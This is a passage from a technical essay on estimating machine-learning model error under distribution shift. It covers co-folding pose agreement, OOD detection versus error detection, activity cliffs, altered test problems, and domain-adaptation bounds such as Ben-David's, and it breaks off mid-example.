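Agreement and similarity were related, with a rank correlation of 0.50, but one was sometimes high when the other was low. The top pose was right in 82.4% of the 205 cases with high agreement and low similarity, but in only 30.7% of the 212 cases with low agreement and high similarity. When cases were grouped by similarity, agreement still predicted whether the top pose was right within each group, with AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.86, so it was not just an indirect measure of similarity.

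Part of the agreement score's advantage comes from geometry. If two poses are more than about 4 Å apart, they cannot both be within 2 Å of the measured pose. Widely scattered poses must therefore include wrong ones, but poses that agree can still all be wrong. On one complex that closely resembled the training data, Chai-1's poses had an agreement score of 0.885 and all failed the test. They were near misses, with a typical error of 2.23 Å, but poses can also agree when they are badly wrong.

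Broster and colleagues point out that the signal depends on how current models behave. A molecule may move between several poses in its pocket, while a crystal structure shows only one. If developers train models to reproduce that variety, their predictions will scatter even when they are right, and agreement will become a worse guide to error.

### Confidence and disagreement between models

A model's own confidence is the easiest rival signal to try because most models already report it. In a test on one protein, it did clearly better than similarity. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* (Kim, Correy and colleagues, 2026) compared predictions with 489 measured structures of different molecules bound to Mac1, part of a SARS-CoV-2 protein. AlphaFold3 placed about 70% of the molecules correctly, and its errors had no meaningful relation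 to how closely each molecule resembled those in the training data. Confidence separated correct from incorrect placements with an AUROC of about 0.75 for AlphaFold3, Chai-1 and Boltz-2.

This does not contradict the trend in Runs N' Poses. Every complex here involved the same protein, and up to 326 structures from the same research programme were public before the training cutoffs, so the pocket was always familiar and only the molecules varied. In MIRAGE, too, the molecule's chemical similarity to known ones had no significant effect on Nesso-1's error once the analysis accounted for family size. For these models, a score based on the molecule alone seems to measure a kind of familiarity that doesn't predict accuracy.

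Confidence is also more useful for some tasks than others. In the tests by Broster and colleagues, it helped to separate complexes that a model got right from those it got wrong. But the most confident of 25 poses was right 60.4% of the time, compared with 58.6% for a random choice. One reason for the small difference is that about three quarters of the sets contained only right or only wrong poses, so the choice could not affect the result.

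Disagreement between separately trained models is another signal that needs no labels. When two models give different answers to a question with one correct answer, at least one of them is wrong. The share of inputs on which they disagree can therefore be no larger than the sum of their error rates:

disagreement ≤ error₁ + error₂

If two models disagree on 30% of a batch, their average error rate is at least 15%, however unfamiliar the batch is. No similarity score gives such a lower limit on error without assumptions. But disagreement gives no upper limit, because models that learned from the same data can make the same mistakes. The pairs of networks that Jiang and Baek describe disagreed with each other about as often as each was wrong, but a developer would need labels to check whether this holds for a new kind of data.

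In some settings, checking whether repeated predictions agree takes more work than measuring distance from the training data. Co-folding models commonly produce 25 poses anyway, so comparing them adds little work. But an ordinary image classifier gives the same answer every time it sees the same image, so the developer has to train several networks or add randomness to get any disagreement.

### Does adding distance help?

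Combining two signals should work better than using either alone if they miss different errors, but a simple average can do worse than the better signal. Broster and colleagues averaged their agreement score with the model's confidence and got an AUROC of 0.851, below the 0.866 for agreement alone. Giving the weaker signal equal weight diluted the stronger one. The same could happen with SAGE, which weights its three measures equally.

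The study did not combine agreement with similarity. Its results within bands of similarity show that agreement adds information beyond similarity, but they don't show whether similarity adds anything to agreement. Testing that would mean checking whether, among complexes with nearly equal agreement, the more familiar ones succeed more often. The best evidence so far that distance adds information comes from CaliPPer, where adding it to importance weighting removed much of the error on some data and very little on others.

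To test whether distance adds anything to the rival signals, a developer with calibration data can fit one model that predicts error from those signals alone and another that also uses distance, then compare the two on a kind of shift that neither was fitted on. If they do equally well, distance adds nothing for that purpose, though the nearest training examples may still help explain a warning.

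### What success near the training data is evidence for

Philosophers of science distinguish between prediction and accommodation. A theory accommodates a fact if somebody built it to fit that fact, and predicts the fact otherwise. Many philosophers think successful predictions support a theory more strongly than accommodations do. In *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?*, Pizzochero and Ratti (2026) apply the distinction to machine learning and conclude that most correct outputs are closer to accommodations, even on inputs the model has never seen.

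The argument depends on what training selects for. Out of all the parameter settings that the model's design allows, training picks one because it captures patterns in the data. The individual examples matter only because they contain those patterns. If a new input contains only patterns that the model was selected to capture, the model was in effect selected to answer it correctly, and a right answer is an accommodation. If the input shares no patterns with the training data, a right answer can only be luck. Real cases from a new source fall between these two extremes.

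Researchers trained a network to recognise cancer in small images of lymph-node tissue from one Dutch hospital, then tested it on 34,904 images from another, which prepares and stains its slides differently. The AUROC for telling cancerous from healthy tissue was 0.98 on new slides from the first hospital and 0.94 on slides from the second. The researchers scored each image by nearest-neighbour distance in the network's own representation, on a scale from 0 to 1. With ten neighbours, the median distance was 0.19 for images the network got wrong and 0.11 for those it got right.

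This is good evidence that errors at the second hospital were more common far from the training data. Pizzochero and Ratti also say that successes far from the training data are unlikely, but the medians don't show that. One in ten correct outputs scored above 0.21. If the network is right on 900 of 1,000 images, at least 90 of the correct outputs and 50 of the 100 wrong ones score above 0.19, so the network would still be right on most images beyond that distance.

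The experiment also lacks a control for difficulty. The training images form two dense groups in the representation, one cancerous and one healthy, with a gap between them. An image in the gap is far from the training data, but it may be there because the tissue is ambiguous rather than because the hospital is new. Distances for the images misclassified at the first hospital would help separate these explanations, but the paper gives distances only for those classified correctly. The researchers also trained networks on the second hospital's images, and it would be useful to check whether those networks fail on the same images.

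Distance may not have added much information beyond the network's confidence here either. Among correct outputs, distance and confidence had a rank correlation of −0.85. Both are computed from the same representation, and images that fall between the groups tend to have low confidence and few neighbours.

The score can also miss differences between new images and the training data. Correct outputs had nearly the same median distance at both hospitals, 0.18 and 0.19 with 1,000 neighbours. Pizzochero and Ratti take this as a sign that the second hospital's images contain mostly familiar patterns. But if the network's representation doesn't record the differences in staining, the images will look familiar even though part of what they contain is new.

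The paper extends the claim to ESM-2, a large protein model that fills in missing parts of sequences. For proteins added to a database years after the model's training data ended, its correct outputs had median distances of 0.16 to 0.22 on a scale up to 1. These low distances mean little without a comparison, because even very unusual proteins would score low if the model represents all proteins in much the same way. The paper gives no distances for the wrong outputs. Each protein also gets a single score, so distance could not separate right from wrong answers within the same protein.

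The claim that models never make pure predictions follows from the definitions, because any success that is not luck must rest on some pattern in the training data. It does not really depend on these experiments. One could say the same about Einstein, whose theory also drew on patterns in known facts. Pizzochero and Ratti reply that general principles, as well as data, guided the choice of his theory, whereas machine learning has only generic constraints. That is less true of some scientific models, such as Boltz-1x, which adds physical rules to steer its predictions away from impossible poses. According to Škrinjar and colleagues, these rules made the poses more plausible but did not change how strongly success depended on similarity.

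Their practical conclusion is convincing even if one rejects the definitions. New images from the first hospital cannot show whether the network recognises cancer or relies partly on that hospital's stain, because either would work there. Success at the second hospital is evidence that the network has learned something the two hospitals share. Tests on data similar to the training data are therefore good evidence that the model will keep working on similar cases, but weak evidence about why it works. A user with unusual cases needs to know why the model works, or needs to test it on cases like those.

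Co-folding models seem to have both learned physics and memorised training data. In *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?*, Hasyim (2026) sampled the full range of structures that Boltz-2 can generate for several proteins. The model produced physically reasonable changes of shape, but with a bias towards states near the training data, which Hasyim reads as a sign of both.

A simple baseline can help show where a good score comes from. In MIRAGE, a predictor that ignored the molecule and gave every protein the average affinity of its family had a correlation of 0.564 when the data were split at random. Nesso-1's overall correlation was 0.588, which alone doesn't show that it can tell a strong binder from a weak one. Yazdani-Jahromi and colleagues tested this by subtracting each family's average and looking at the remaining differences within families. Nesso-1's correlation was then 0.536 in the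 largest families and −0.046 in families with two to five structures. It can rank molecules for a well-studied family but shows no sign of doing so in the small families.

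## Finding inputs where similarity and error disagree

Even when error rises with distance on average, a model gets some familiar inputs wrong and some unfamiliar ones right. Averages hide both, so a tester has to look for them directly. If a developer accepts familiar inputs and refuses unfamiliar ones, there are four possible outcomes:

| | Model is right | Model is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar input, accepted** | Useful answer | Missed error |
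| **Unfamiliar input, refused** | Needless refusal | Caught error |

Missed errors make the filter unsafe, and needless refusals make it expensive.

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that developers often confuse the rows of this table with its columns. Whether an input is OOD depends on the task and the training data, so it is the same for every model trained on those data, while being "out of model scope", their term for inputs that the model gets wrong, depends on the particular model. They think developers should judge a filter by how well it catches errors rather than OOD inputs.

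### What a perfect detector would miss

To test how much the difference matters, Guérin and colleagues took three image collections as familiar data and paired each with nine foreign sets. Three of the nine contained new classes, three contained brightened, blurred or pixelated images, and three contained images altered to fool the network. Using two networks for each pairing gave 54 scenarios. They knew where every image came from, so they could simulate a perfect OOD detector and count how many of the network's errors it would reject.

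Such a detector should work best on inputs from new classes, because the network always misclassifies them. Even so, the detector missed more than 7% of the errors in most of the new-class scenarios. It missed a larger share with altered images and deliberate attacks, where it also rejected many correct answers.

The accuracy figures for one network on CIFAR-10 show how this happens. The network was right on 93.7% of ordinary test images, 80.4% of images brightened by a factor of 2, and 55.2% of those brightened by a factor of 3. For 10,000 ordinary images and 10,000 at a factor of 3, the table would be:

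| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 9,370 | 630 |
| Brightened images | 5,520 | 4,480 |

A perfect detector would catch 4,480 of the 5,110 errors, or 88%, and reject 5,520 correct answers. At a factor of 2, it would catch only 76% of the errors and reject 8,040 correct answers.

The proportion of brightened images matters even more. If only 100 are mixed with the 10,000 ordinary images, they account for about 45 errors, and the detector misses the other 630, or 93% of the total. When unfamiliar inputs are rare, most errors can come from familiar ones, even though each unfamiliar input is much more likely to produce an error.

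Guérin and colleagues also compared six real detectors, and the ranking depended on whether they counted errors caught or foreign images caught. One detector, Outside-the-Box, draws boxes around the training representations and rejects whatever falls outside. It was clearly the most cautious of the six only when they counted errors caught.

### Ordinary errors

The 630 errors on ordinary images have common causes, such as ambiguous images, rare poses and wrong test labels. To find such errors, a tester needs only a labelled test set from the familiar source. The tester sorts the misclassified images from most to least familiar and examines those at the top of the list. At 93.7% accuracy, 1,000 labelled images would give about 63 errors to sort.

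A better distance measure can remove only some of these errors. If the distance uses the network's own features, a cat that the network misclassifies as a dog will often lie near the training dogs, because the network computes its answer from the same features. Dogs and cats overlapped in this way in Li and colleagues' three-class experiment.

*SENA* (Ferreira, Guerin and colleagues) tries to improve the distance by using the network's mistakes on its own training data. For each class, the method stores the most typical correctly classified examples. It measures their distances from one another and from the training examples of that class that the network misclassified, then sets a threshold where the two ranges overlap. When the network assigns a new image to a class, the method rejects the answer if the image's average distance from that class's stored examples exceeds the threshold.

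In 16 tests with new classes, SENA tied for the best average rank among five methods at separating right answers from wrong ones. But those tests are weak evidence about ordinary errors, because images from the new classes probably accounted for most of the wrong answers. SENA also has few mistakes to learn from. One network used by Guérin and colleagues misclassified only 127 of its 50,000 training images, about 13 per class.

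A simpler way to use the same mistakes is to leave them out of the reference data, because one misclassified outlier can stretch a box far beyond the typical examples of its class. When Guérin and colleagues removed misclassified examples from a basic version of Outside-the-Box, the share of errors it caught rose from 75% to 77%, while the share of its rejections that were justified stayed at about 68%. The gain is small, but removing the examples takes almost no extra work and needs no new labels.

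### Small changes that alter the correct answer

In some tasks, a tiny difference between two inputs can greatly change the correct answer. Chemists call two molecules an activity cliff if they have nearly the same structure but very different effects on the same target. Suppose a known molecule works at a concentration of 10 nanomolar, and a new one that differs by a single small group needs 1,000 nanomolar. A model that assumes similar molecules work at the same concentration will be wrong by a factor of 100, even though the new molecule has a high similarity score.

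A tester can look for cliffs in existing data by dividing the difference in activity by the difference in structure:

|Aᵢ − Aⱼ| / (1 − sᵢⱼ)

where A is activity on a logarithmic scale and s is the similarity of the two molecules, from 0 to 1. If the pair above has a similarity of 0.9, the index is 2/0.1 = 20. The same difference in activity at a similarity of 0.2 gives only 2.5. The tester keeps one molecule from each high-scoring pair out of training and measures the model's error on these molecules separately. This takes measured activities for both molecules, which drug companies often have because their chemists make many close variants of a promising molecule.

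Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, give a simulated example of a cliff. They added methyl groups, each a carbon atom with three hydrogens, one at a time to glucose in the pocket of an enzyme. In physics simulations, the probability that the glucose stayed bound was 0.91 with no methyl groups, 0.81 with one and 0.06 with two. The four co-folding models they tested did not follow this pattern. Chai-1 moved the glucose out of the pocket after the first methyl group, earlier than in the simulations. Boltz-1 still placed it close to the pocket when every available site had a methyl group.

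A distance based on the molecule alone cannot solve this problem, because a methyl group that ruins binding to one protein may be harmless to binding with another. If the nearest training molecules have very different activities, though, a developer can flag the new molecule however close it is to them. This won't work for a cliff that nobody has measured yet.

### Binding sites that no longer bind

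Masters and colleagues also altered proteins, starting with CDK2 bound to ATP, a common molecule in cells. They made three versions of CDK2, each replacing the eleven amino acids whose side chains touch ATP. One version used glycine, which has almost no side chain, to remove the contacts. Another used phenylalanine, which is bulky, to fill the pocket where ATP binds. The last used amino acids very different from the originals in size and polarity. CDK2 has about 300 amino acids, so a similarity score based on the whole sequence would still be about 96%.

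All four models kept ATP in the same pose after the glycine change. After the other changes, they still tended to place ATP in the original pocket, sometimes with atoms overlapping. Their training data included CDK2 with ATP, but that does not fully explain the result, because three of the models also kept nearly the same pose on a second protein that was not in the training data. The fourth had failed on that protein even before it was altered.

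The researchers then applied the changes to 285 complexes and ran AlphaFold3 on them. More than half of the poses that AlphaFold3 had predicted correctly stayed the same after the site was disrupted. The model's confidence scores were little help in identifying these errors. Among complexes with scores above 80, the predicted pose still matched the original in 42 to 52% of cases, depending on the change, compared with 78% without any change.

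No laboratory measured where these molecules go in the altered proteins. For CDK2, the evidence comes from simulations like those for glucose:

| CDK2 site | Probability that ATP stays bound |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.61 |
| Glycine | 0.42 |
| Phenylalanine | 0.00 |
| Dissimilar amino acids | 0.00 |

Keeping ATP in place is therefore clearly wrong for the last two changes but not for glycine, where ATP can still bind to the protein's backbone. The published simulations do not cover the 285 complexes, so the share of unchanged poses that are wrong is uncertain. A co-folding model also has to place the molecule somewhere, so it cannot output "does not bind", although it can output low confidence.

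Masters and colleagues suggest that the models fail because they rely heavily on an alignment of related proteins and on known structures used as templates. When a few amino acids change, the search results probably stay the same, and so does much of the model's input. The alignment that rescued many of Boltz-2's predictions for unfamiliar families may therefore also prevent a model from responding to a decisive mutation.

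A score that compared only the amino acids that touch the molecule would help here, because all eleven would differ and the altered site would look new. However, it would also flag mutations that barely affect binding. A tester can find the problem without any score by making a change whose effect is known and checking whether the prediction changes accordingly. The only label needed is the expected effect, which can come from an experiment, a simulation or, for drastic changes, basic chemistry.

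The four models in that study are no longer the newest, but later work points to similar weaknesses. According to *Towards Accurate Prediction of Mutation-Induced Changes in Protein Structure* (2026), Boltz-2 was about as limited as AlphaFold3 at predicting how much a mutation deforms a protein, especially for very disruptive mutations. Hasyim cites several studies in which co-folding models still predicted a memorised pose after mutations disrupted the pocket, but also one in which models correctly predicted hidden pockets opening in response to a molecule.

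Predictions of binding strength also get worse for mutated proteins. In *BoltzOmics*, Boltz-2's predictions had an average correlation with experiment of 0.74 to 0.76 for unmutated proteins and 0.48 to 0.60 for mutants. Correlations for conventional docking programs also fell, from about 0.45–0.50 to 0.36–0.40, so some of Boltz-2's drop may come from the mutant cases being harder or having a different spread of measured values. Boltz-2 was still the best of the compared methods for both groups.

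Whether a prediction counts as an error can depend on which part of it the tester checks. *Benchmarking Protein–Ligand Cofolding Models* describes a 2025 structure of the protein LRRK2 bound to a drug-like molecule. One amino acid in the binding site points in a direction that no earlier structure in the archive had shown. Predictions that got the protein's overall fold right placed the molecule within 1.3 Å of its measured position. But Boltz-2 and RoseTTAFold3 gave the amino acid its usual orientation, an error that a tester who checked only the molecule's position would have missed. Only AlphaFold3, with inputs biased towards the right state, recovered the new orientation.

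### Altered problems for language models

It is easy to change a text problem's answer while keeping nearly all its wording. In the Monty Hall puzzle, a contestant picks one of three doors, and the host, who knows where the prize is, opens another door with no prize behind it. Switching to the remaining door wins with probability 2/3. If the host instead opens one of the other doors at random and happens to reveal no prize, switching wins with probability 1/2. The two versions can share nearly all their words, so the altered one will count as very familiar under a distance based on wording.

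To test a language model for this weakness, a tester writes an altered version of each known problem and has an expert check the new answer. The tester also records the model's wrong answers, because one that matches the original solution suggests that the model is answering the original problem. For example, a model might solve 90 of 100 originals but only 70 of the altered versions. If 25 of its 30 mistakes on the altered versions repeat the original answer, the resemblance is probably the cause. If only two do, the altered problems may just be harder.

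A control set should contain rewordings that change about as much text as the alterations do but leave the answer the same. If the model fails on those too, it is sensitive to wording in general. Each model needs its own test with new alterations, because developers may train later models on published variants. A distance measure that gives extra weight to the words that determine the answer could flag some altered problems, but choosing those words would require understanding the problem.

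### Labelling rules that change

Sometimes the correct answer changes while the input stays the same. In 2017, the American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association lowered the blood pressure at which they diagnose hypertension from 140/90 to 130/80, so a patient with a reading of 135/85 now met the definition. A model trained on older diagnoses would give that patient the wrong label, even though the patient's data would be as similar to the training data as before. The faulty streaming database described by Leest and colleagues had a similar effect, because a row of zeros no longer meant an inactive customer.

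Provably, no distance computed from inputs alone can detect a change in how the inputs relate to the labels. Sun, Zhang and Watkins (2026) show this in simulations in *Quantifying Data Similarity Using Cross Learning*. In five of their seven settings, they kept the distribution of inputs fixed and changed only how the inputs relate to the labels. Two common input distances did not change, so their correlation with the true similarity of the tasks was 0.

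Their alternative, the Cross-Learning Score, uses labels from both datasets. It trains one model on each dataset, tests each model on the other dataset, and subtracts the error that a model trained on that dataset makes there:

CLS = ½[(e_AB − e_BB) + (e_BA − e_AA)]

where e_AB is the error on dataset B of a model trained on A. For example, if models make 5% errors on A and 7% on B when trained on the same dataset, but 28% on A and 30% on B when trained on the other, the score is ½[(0.30 − 0.07) + (0.28 − 0.05)] = 0.23. In every simulated setting, the score ranked the pairs of datasets perfectly by how closely their tasks matched.

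Sun and colleagues also compared one hospital's data on deaths after intensive care with data from ten other hospitals. Six were similar enough that sharing data seemed likely to help, four were uncertain, and none crossed the threshold for a clearly different task. With real data, a high score would not prove that the labelling rule had changed, because a model can also do badly on another hospital's data if its training data included too few patients like them.

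A more direct test is to ask today's labeller to relabel some old inputs. Since the inputs are identical, any disagreement beyond the labeller's usual inconsistency means the rule has changed. A second set of labels made under the old rule would show how much inconsistency to expect.

Labeling a small random sample of new cases can reveal a large change. Suppose a model with two possible answers used to be wrong 5% of the time, and a new rule reverses the correct answer in a random 20% of cases. Its error rate rises to 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 95% = 23%, so 50 randomly chosen cases would probably include about 12 errors instead of two or three. If the rule reverses the answer in only 1% of cases, the error rate is 5.9%, and 50 labels will not reveal the difference. Labeling cases near the suspected change, such as patients with readings between the old and new limits, is then better.

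### Small changes that affect only the model

Some small changes to an input alter the model's answer without changing the correct answer. They can come from a faulty sensor or from somebody trying to fool the model, and a person may not notice them. The distance between the original and changed inputs, computed on the raw data, is often tiny.

Testing for such inputs takes few new labels, because the tester can change a labelled input in a way that should not affect the correct answer and reuse the original label. If the model's answer changes, it has made an error on at least one of the two versions. Somebody should also check that the change hasn't made the input unrecognisable. A similarity score based on the model's internal features may detect accidental changes, but somebody who knows how the score works can look for changes that cause errors and keep the score high. A fixed set of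 test examples therefore gives less assurance against deliberate attacks than testing by somebody who tries to defeat both the model and the score.

### Unfamiliar inputs answered correctly

The opposite disagreement occurs when new data look very different but the model is still accurate. In *On the Importance of Feature Separability in Predicting Out-Of-Distribution Error*, Xie, Wei and colleagues (2023) took a network trained on CIFAR-10 and tested it on CIFAR-10 test images altered by noise, blur, fog and other effects. They measured how far each altered set was from the training data using Fréchet distance, which compares the mean and covariance of two collections of representations. Two sets had almost the same distance, 223.36 and 224.04, but the network's accuracy was 61.06% on one and 46.99% on the other.

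This shows that sets at the same distance can have quite different error rates. It is weaker evidence that accuracy can stay high at a large distance, since 61% is also poor. Fréchet distance was still a useful guide overall. It explained about 85 to 87% of the variation in error on average across all the altered sets, depending on the original dataset. On one of the three datasets, it did clearly better than the network's average confidence.

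One reason a large shift may do no harm is that most directions in a classifier's representation have no effect on its scores. The last layer typically computes the class scores as Wz + b, where z is the representation, W is a table of weights and b is a list of constants. If a shift adds δ to z, the scores change by Wδ, so the answer stays the same whenever Wδ = 0, however large δ is. With ten classes and a representation of 2,048 numbers, this is true of at least 2,038 independent directions.

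Leaving those directions out of the distance would prevent some needless refusals. But a new class might differ from the training data mainly in those directions, and the model would then accept inputs from that class and get them wrong.

Xie and colleagues instead measure how well the new images separate into groups. Their dispersion score sorts the images by the class that the network assigns and computes

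S = log[Σ mⱼ‖μ̄ − μⱼ‖² / (k − 1)]

where mⱼ is the number of images in group j, μⱼ is the group's centre, μ̄ is the centre of all the images and k is the number of classes. A higher score means that the groups lie farther apart. It explained 96 to 97% of the variation in error on average and needed no training data. The developer still has to fit the relation between score and error on labelled sets. Images of new classes could also form well-separated groups with every answer wrong.

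A tester can find needless refusals by labeling a random sample of the refused inputs and comparing the labels with what the model would have answered. This requires the system to record the model's answer even when the user never sees it. With 100 labels, the estimated error rate among refused inputs will usually be within about 10 percentage points of the true rate.

That error rate helps to decide whether refusing is worthwhile. Suppose that each refused case goes to an expert who always gets it right, that a review costs r and that an error costs c. Refusing a group of inputs with error rate p then pays only if

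p × c > r

For the images brightened by a factor of 2, p is 0.196, so refusing is worthwhile only if an error costs more than about five reviews. At a factor of 3, the threshold falls to about 2.2 reviews. For new classes, where every answer is wrong, refusing is worthwhile if an error costs more than one review. Refusing all unfamiliar inputs can therefore be worthwhile for new classes but wasteful for slightly brightened photographs.

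## What can be proved about error on new data

A tester may find errors on familiar inputs, but finding none does not prove that there are none. Claim 4, that the error rate is at most x with a stated probability, needs a proof, and every such proof requires an assumption that testers can seldom confirm from unlabelled inputs.

### A limit from distance

Suppose a model f predicts a number and g(x) is the correct value. At a training input x₀ the model's error is r, and a new input x lies at distance d from x₀. Suppose also that the model's output changes by at most K per unit of distance, and the correct value by at most L. The error at x then has three parts:

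|f(x) − g(x)| ≤ |f(x) − f(x₀)| + |f(x₀) − g(x₀)| + |g(x₀) − g(x)|

The first part is at most Kd, the second is r, and the third is at most Ld. Therefore

error at x ≤ r + (K + L)d

With r = 0.1, K = 2, L = 3 and d = 0.2, the error is at most 0.1 + (2 + 3) × 0.2 = 1.1. It can be that large if the model's output rises by 2 per unit of distance on the way to x while the correct value falls by 3. Usually the output and the correct value move at least partly together, so the error is smaller.

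A developer can calculate an upper limit on K from the model itself. Each layer of a neural network stretches distances by at most some factor, and the product of these factors is an upper limit on K for the whole network. This limit is valid but often far too high. Ten layers that each stretch distances by at most 2 give a limit of 1,024, even if the network's output never changes nearly that fast.

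However, L is a fact about the world, and labelled data can show that a proposed L is too low but not that it is high enough, because the true output may change more steeply between the measured points. Unlabelled inputs give no information about L. The two molecules in the earlier example of an activity cliff differed by 2 on a logarithmic scale at a distance of 0.1, so L is at least 20 for that task. At d = 0.2, the limit is then at least 4 on the same scale, a factor of 10,000 in concentration, which is too loose to be useful to a chemist.

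Whether a finite L exists also depends on which features the distance compares. If it compares only colour, plain water and a colourless acid are at distance zero but have different correct answers, so no finite L exists.

When the answers are classes, the correct answer jumps at the boundary between them, so L is not finite there either. A developer can instead assume that any two inputs with different correct labels are at least some distance ρ apart. A new input closer than ρ to a labelled example must then have the same label. ρ can be no larger than the distance between the closest two training examples with different labels, and it may be smaller.

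### A limit for a whole batch

The best-known limit for a batch comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. They call the distribution behind the training data the source and the distribution behind the new data the target. For tasks with two possible answers, and for any model h in a class of models H, such as all linear classifiers,

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½d(S, T) + λ

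where ε_T(h) is the model's error rate on the target and ε_S(h) is its error rate on the source, which a developer can measure on held-out data.

The middle term, half the divergence d(S, T), compares the source and target inputs. Any two models in H disagree on some fraction of source inputs and some fraction of target inputs. The term is the largest gap between those two fractions across all pairs of models in H. If one pair disagrees on 3% of source inputs and 13% of target inputs, and no pair has a larger gap, the term is 10 percentage points.

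The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source error and target error that any single model in H could reach. If the model with the lowest sum is wrong on 1% of the source and 3% of the target, λ is 4%. For a deployed model with a source error of 5%, the limit is 5 + 10 + 4 = 19%.

The proof takes three steps. Let h* be the model that achieves λ.

1. On the target, h is wrong at most as often as h* is wrong plus how often h and h* disagree.
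2. They disagree on the target at most ½d(S, T) more often than on the source.
3. On the source, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*) of the time.

Adding these up gives the bound, with the two errors of h* making up λ.

Unlabelled inputs are enough to estimate the divergence, but the estimate needs a safety margin. Its size depends on the VC dimension of H, the largest number of points that models in H can label in every possible way. Linear classifiers on nine features have a VC dimension of 10. With 10,000 unlabelled inputs from each distribution and a 5% chance of failure, the margin in the paper's theorem is 0.57, which is already larger than the 0.5 error rate of random guessing. Reducing it to 0.05 takes about two million inputs from each distribution. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution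 Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, say that the divergence is often infeasible to compute and that bounds of this type are usually too loose to be useful.

A larger model class H may contain a model that does well on both distributions, which lowers λ, but it also contains more pairs of models, so the divergence stays the same or rises.

Nobody can estimate λ without target labels, because it includes an error rate on the target. If every target label flipped, as in the earlier example of cats and dogs, the available data would stay the same, but λ could rise from 0 to nearly 1. A developer who reports only the first two terms has assumed that λ is small.

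### Identical features with opposite labels

One way to reduce the divergence is to learn features that make the source and target look alike, as the networks that Tran audited do. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, constructed an example in which this makes a solvable problem unsolvable.

Source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and the correct label is 1 above −1/2 and 0 otherwise. Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and the correct label is 1 below 3/2 and 0 otherwise. A simple rule that outputs 1 between −1/2 and 3/2 and 0 elsewhere labels both sets of inputs correctly, so λ is 0 for any class that contains this rule.

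Now a feature map adds 1 to every source input and subtracts 1 from every target input. Both sets of inputs are then spread evenly between 0 and 1:

| Original input | Comes from | Correct label | Mapped input |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | source | 0 | 0.2 |
| −0.2 | source | 1 | 0.8 |
| 1.2 | target | 1 | 0.2 |
| 1.8 | target | 0 | 0.8 |

A classifier that sees only the mapped input gives the same answer for both distributions at 0.8, so it is right for one and wrong for the other. The same holds at every point between 0 and 1, so every classifier's source and target error rates sum to 1. A model with a source error of 2% has a target error of 98%, and further training on the source raises the target error.

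The bound still holds because λ has risen from 0 to 1, but a developer can see only the low source error and the zero divergence. Any similarity score computed on the mapped features will indicate that the target data match the source data. The original problem was a pure covariate shift, since one rule gave the correct label everywhere. The map made the labelling rule differ between source and target, so the covariate shift assumption can hold for the raw inputs and fail for the representation in which a developer measures distance.

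*Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) gives a similar warning that learning such features can introduce an error nobody can observe.

The map in this example is contrived, but a related problem arises whenever the two distributions contain different proportions of each class. Suppose 50% of source examples and 90% of target examples are positive. If the features have the same distribution in both sets, a classifier must label the same share of each set positive. Whatever that share is, its error rates on the two sets add up to at least 40%. Zhao and colleagues prove an inequality that also covers features whose distributions only partly match, but the minimum it gives for this case is just 7%.

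They saw signs of the problem in practice when they trained networks to recognise digits from one collection while making the features of a second collection look like those of the first. The two collections contained the ten digits in different proportions. In four such tests, accuracy on the second collection rose quickly, in fewer than ten iterations, and then gradually fell, while training accuracy on the first kept rising.

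### What the inputs cannot settle

In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) considered every algorithm that uses labelled source data and unlabelled target data to produce a classifier for the target. They examined three assumptions: that the source and target inputs are similar, as measured by the divergence; that λ is small; and that the shift is a pure covariate shift. The first two together support the bound above. They proved that no such algorithm is guaranteed to succeed under covariate shift and only one of the other two assumptions.

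One of their examples has similar inputs and a pure covariate shift. Points lie at equal, tiny steps along a line and alternate between the target and the source. Every target point has the label 1 and every source point the label 0. No point belongs to both sets, so no input has two labels and the covariate shift assumption holds. With 1,000 points in each set, the shares of the target and the source that fall in any interval differ by at most 0.1 percentage points. Every target point also lies right next to a source point. But a model that always predicts 0 is right on every source point and wrong on every target point. In the distance bound, L is enormous for this example.

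For the other combination, suppose H contains rules of the form "1 below t, otherwise 0". All source inputs lie below 0.4 and have the label 1, while all target inputs lie between 0.5 and 0.9. Every target label is 0 if the true t is 0.45, and 1 if the true t is 1. In both cases, λ is 0, the shift is a pure covariate shift, and the available data are the same. Any classifier's target error rates in the two cases sum to 1.

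Covariate shift does support a guarantee if the developer also knows how much more common any input can be in the target. If no kind of input is more than W times as common in the target as in the source, the target error rate is at most W times the source error rate:

ε_T ≤ W × ε_S

With W = 3 and a source error of 2%, the target error is at most 6%. This does not contradict the impossibility results. In the alternating example, W is infinite because the source contains no target points. If the source included each target point with a very small probability, W would be finite but huge, and the bound would still be useless.

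Even estimating such ratios can take a lot of data when there are many possible inputs. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, found that the total number of examples needed grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows, even under very strong assumptions. They also describe settings where most of those examples can be unlabelled, so unlabelled target data can provably help when the assumptions hold.

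Reweighting the training data to match the target is a popular way to use unlabelled inputs. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* also describes pairs of tasks that look the same from the available data, where reweighting greatly improves the trained model on one task and badly harms it on the other.

These results are about learning a good classifier. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proved a similar result about estimating the accuracy of an existing classifier. Even a developer who perfectly knows the source distribution, including its labels, and the distribution of target inputs cannot determine the target accuracy of an arbitrary classifier unless some further assumption uniquely fixes the target's labelling rule. So no method of estimating accuracy from unlabelled data works for every kind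 of shift.

A medical test shows how two reasonable assumptions can give different answers. Among 1,000 patients, 500 are ill, and the test is positive for 400 of the ill patients and none of the healthy ones. A model that answers "ill" when the test is positive and "healthy" otherwise is wrong about 100 patients, or 10%. At a new clinic, 8% of patients test positive.

- If the shift is a covariate shift, a patient with a negative result still has a 100/600 chance of being ill. The error rate is 0.92 × 1/6, or about 15%.
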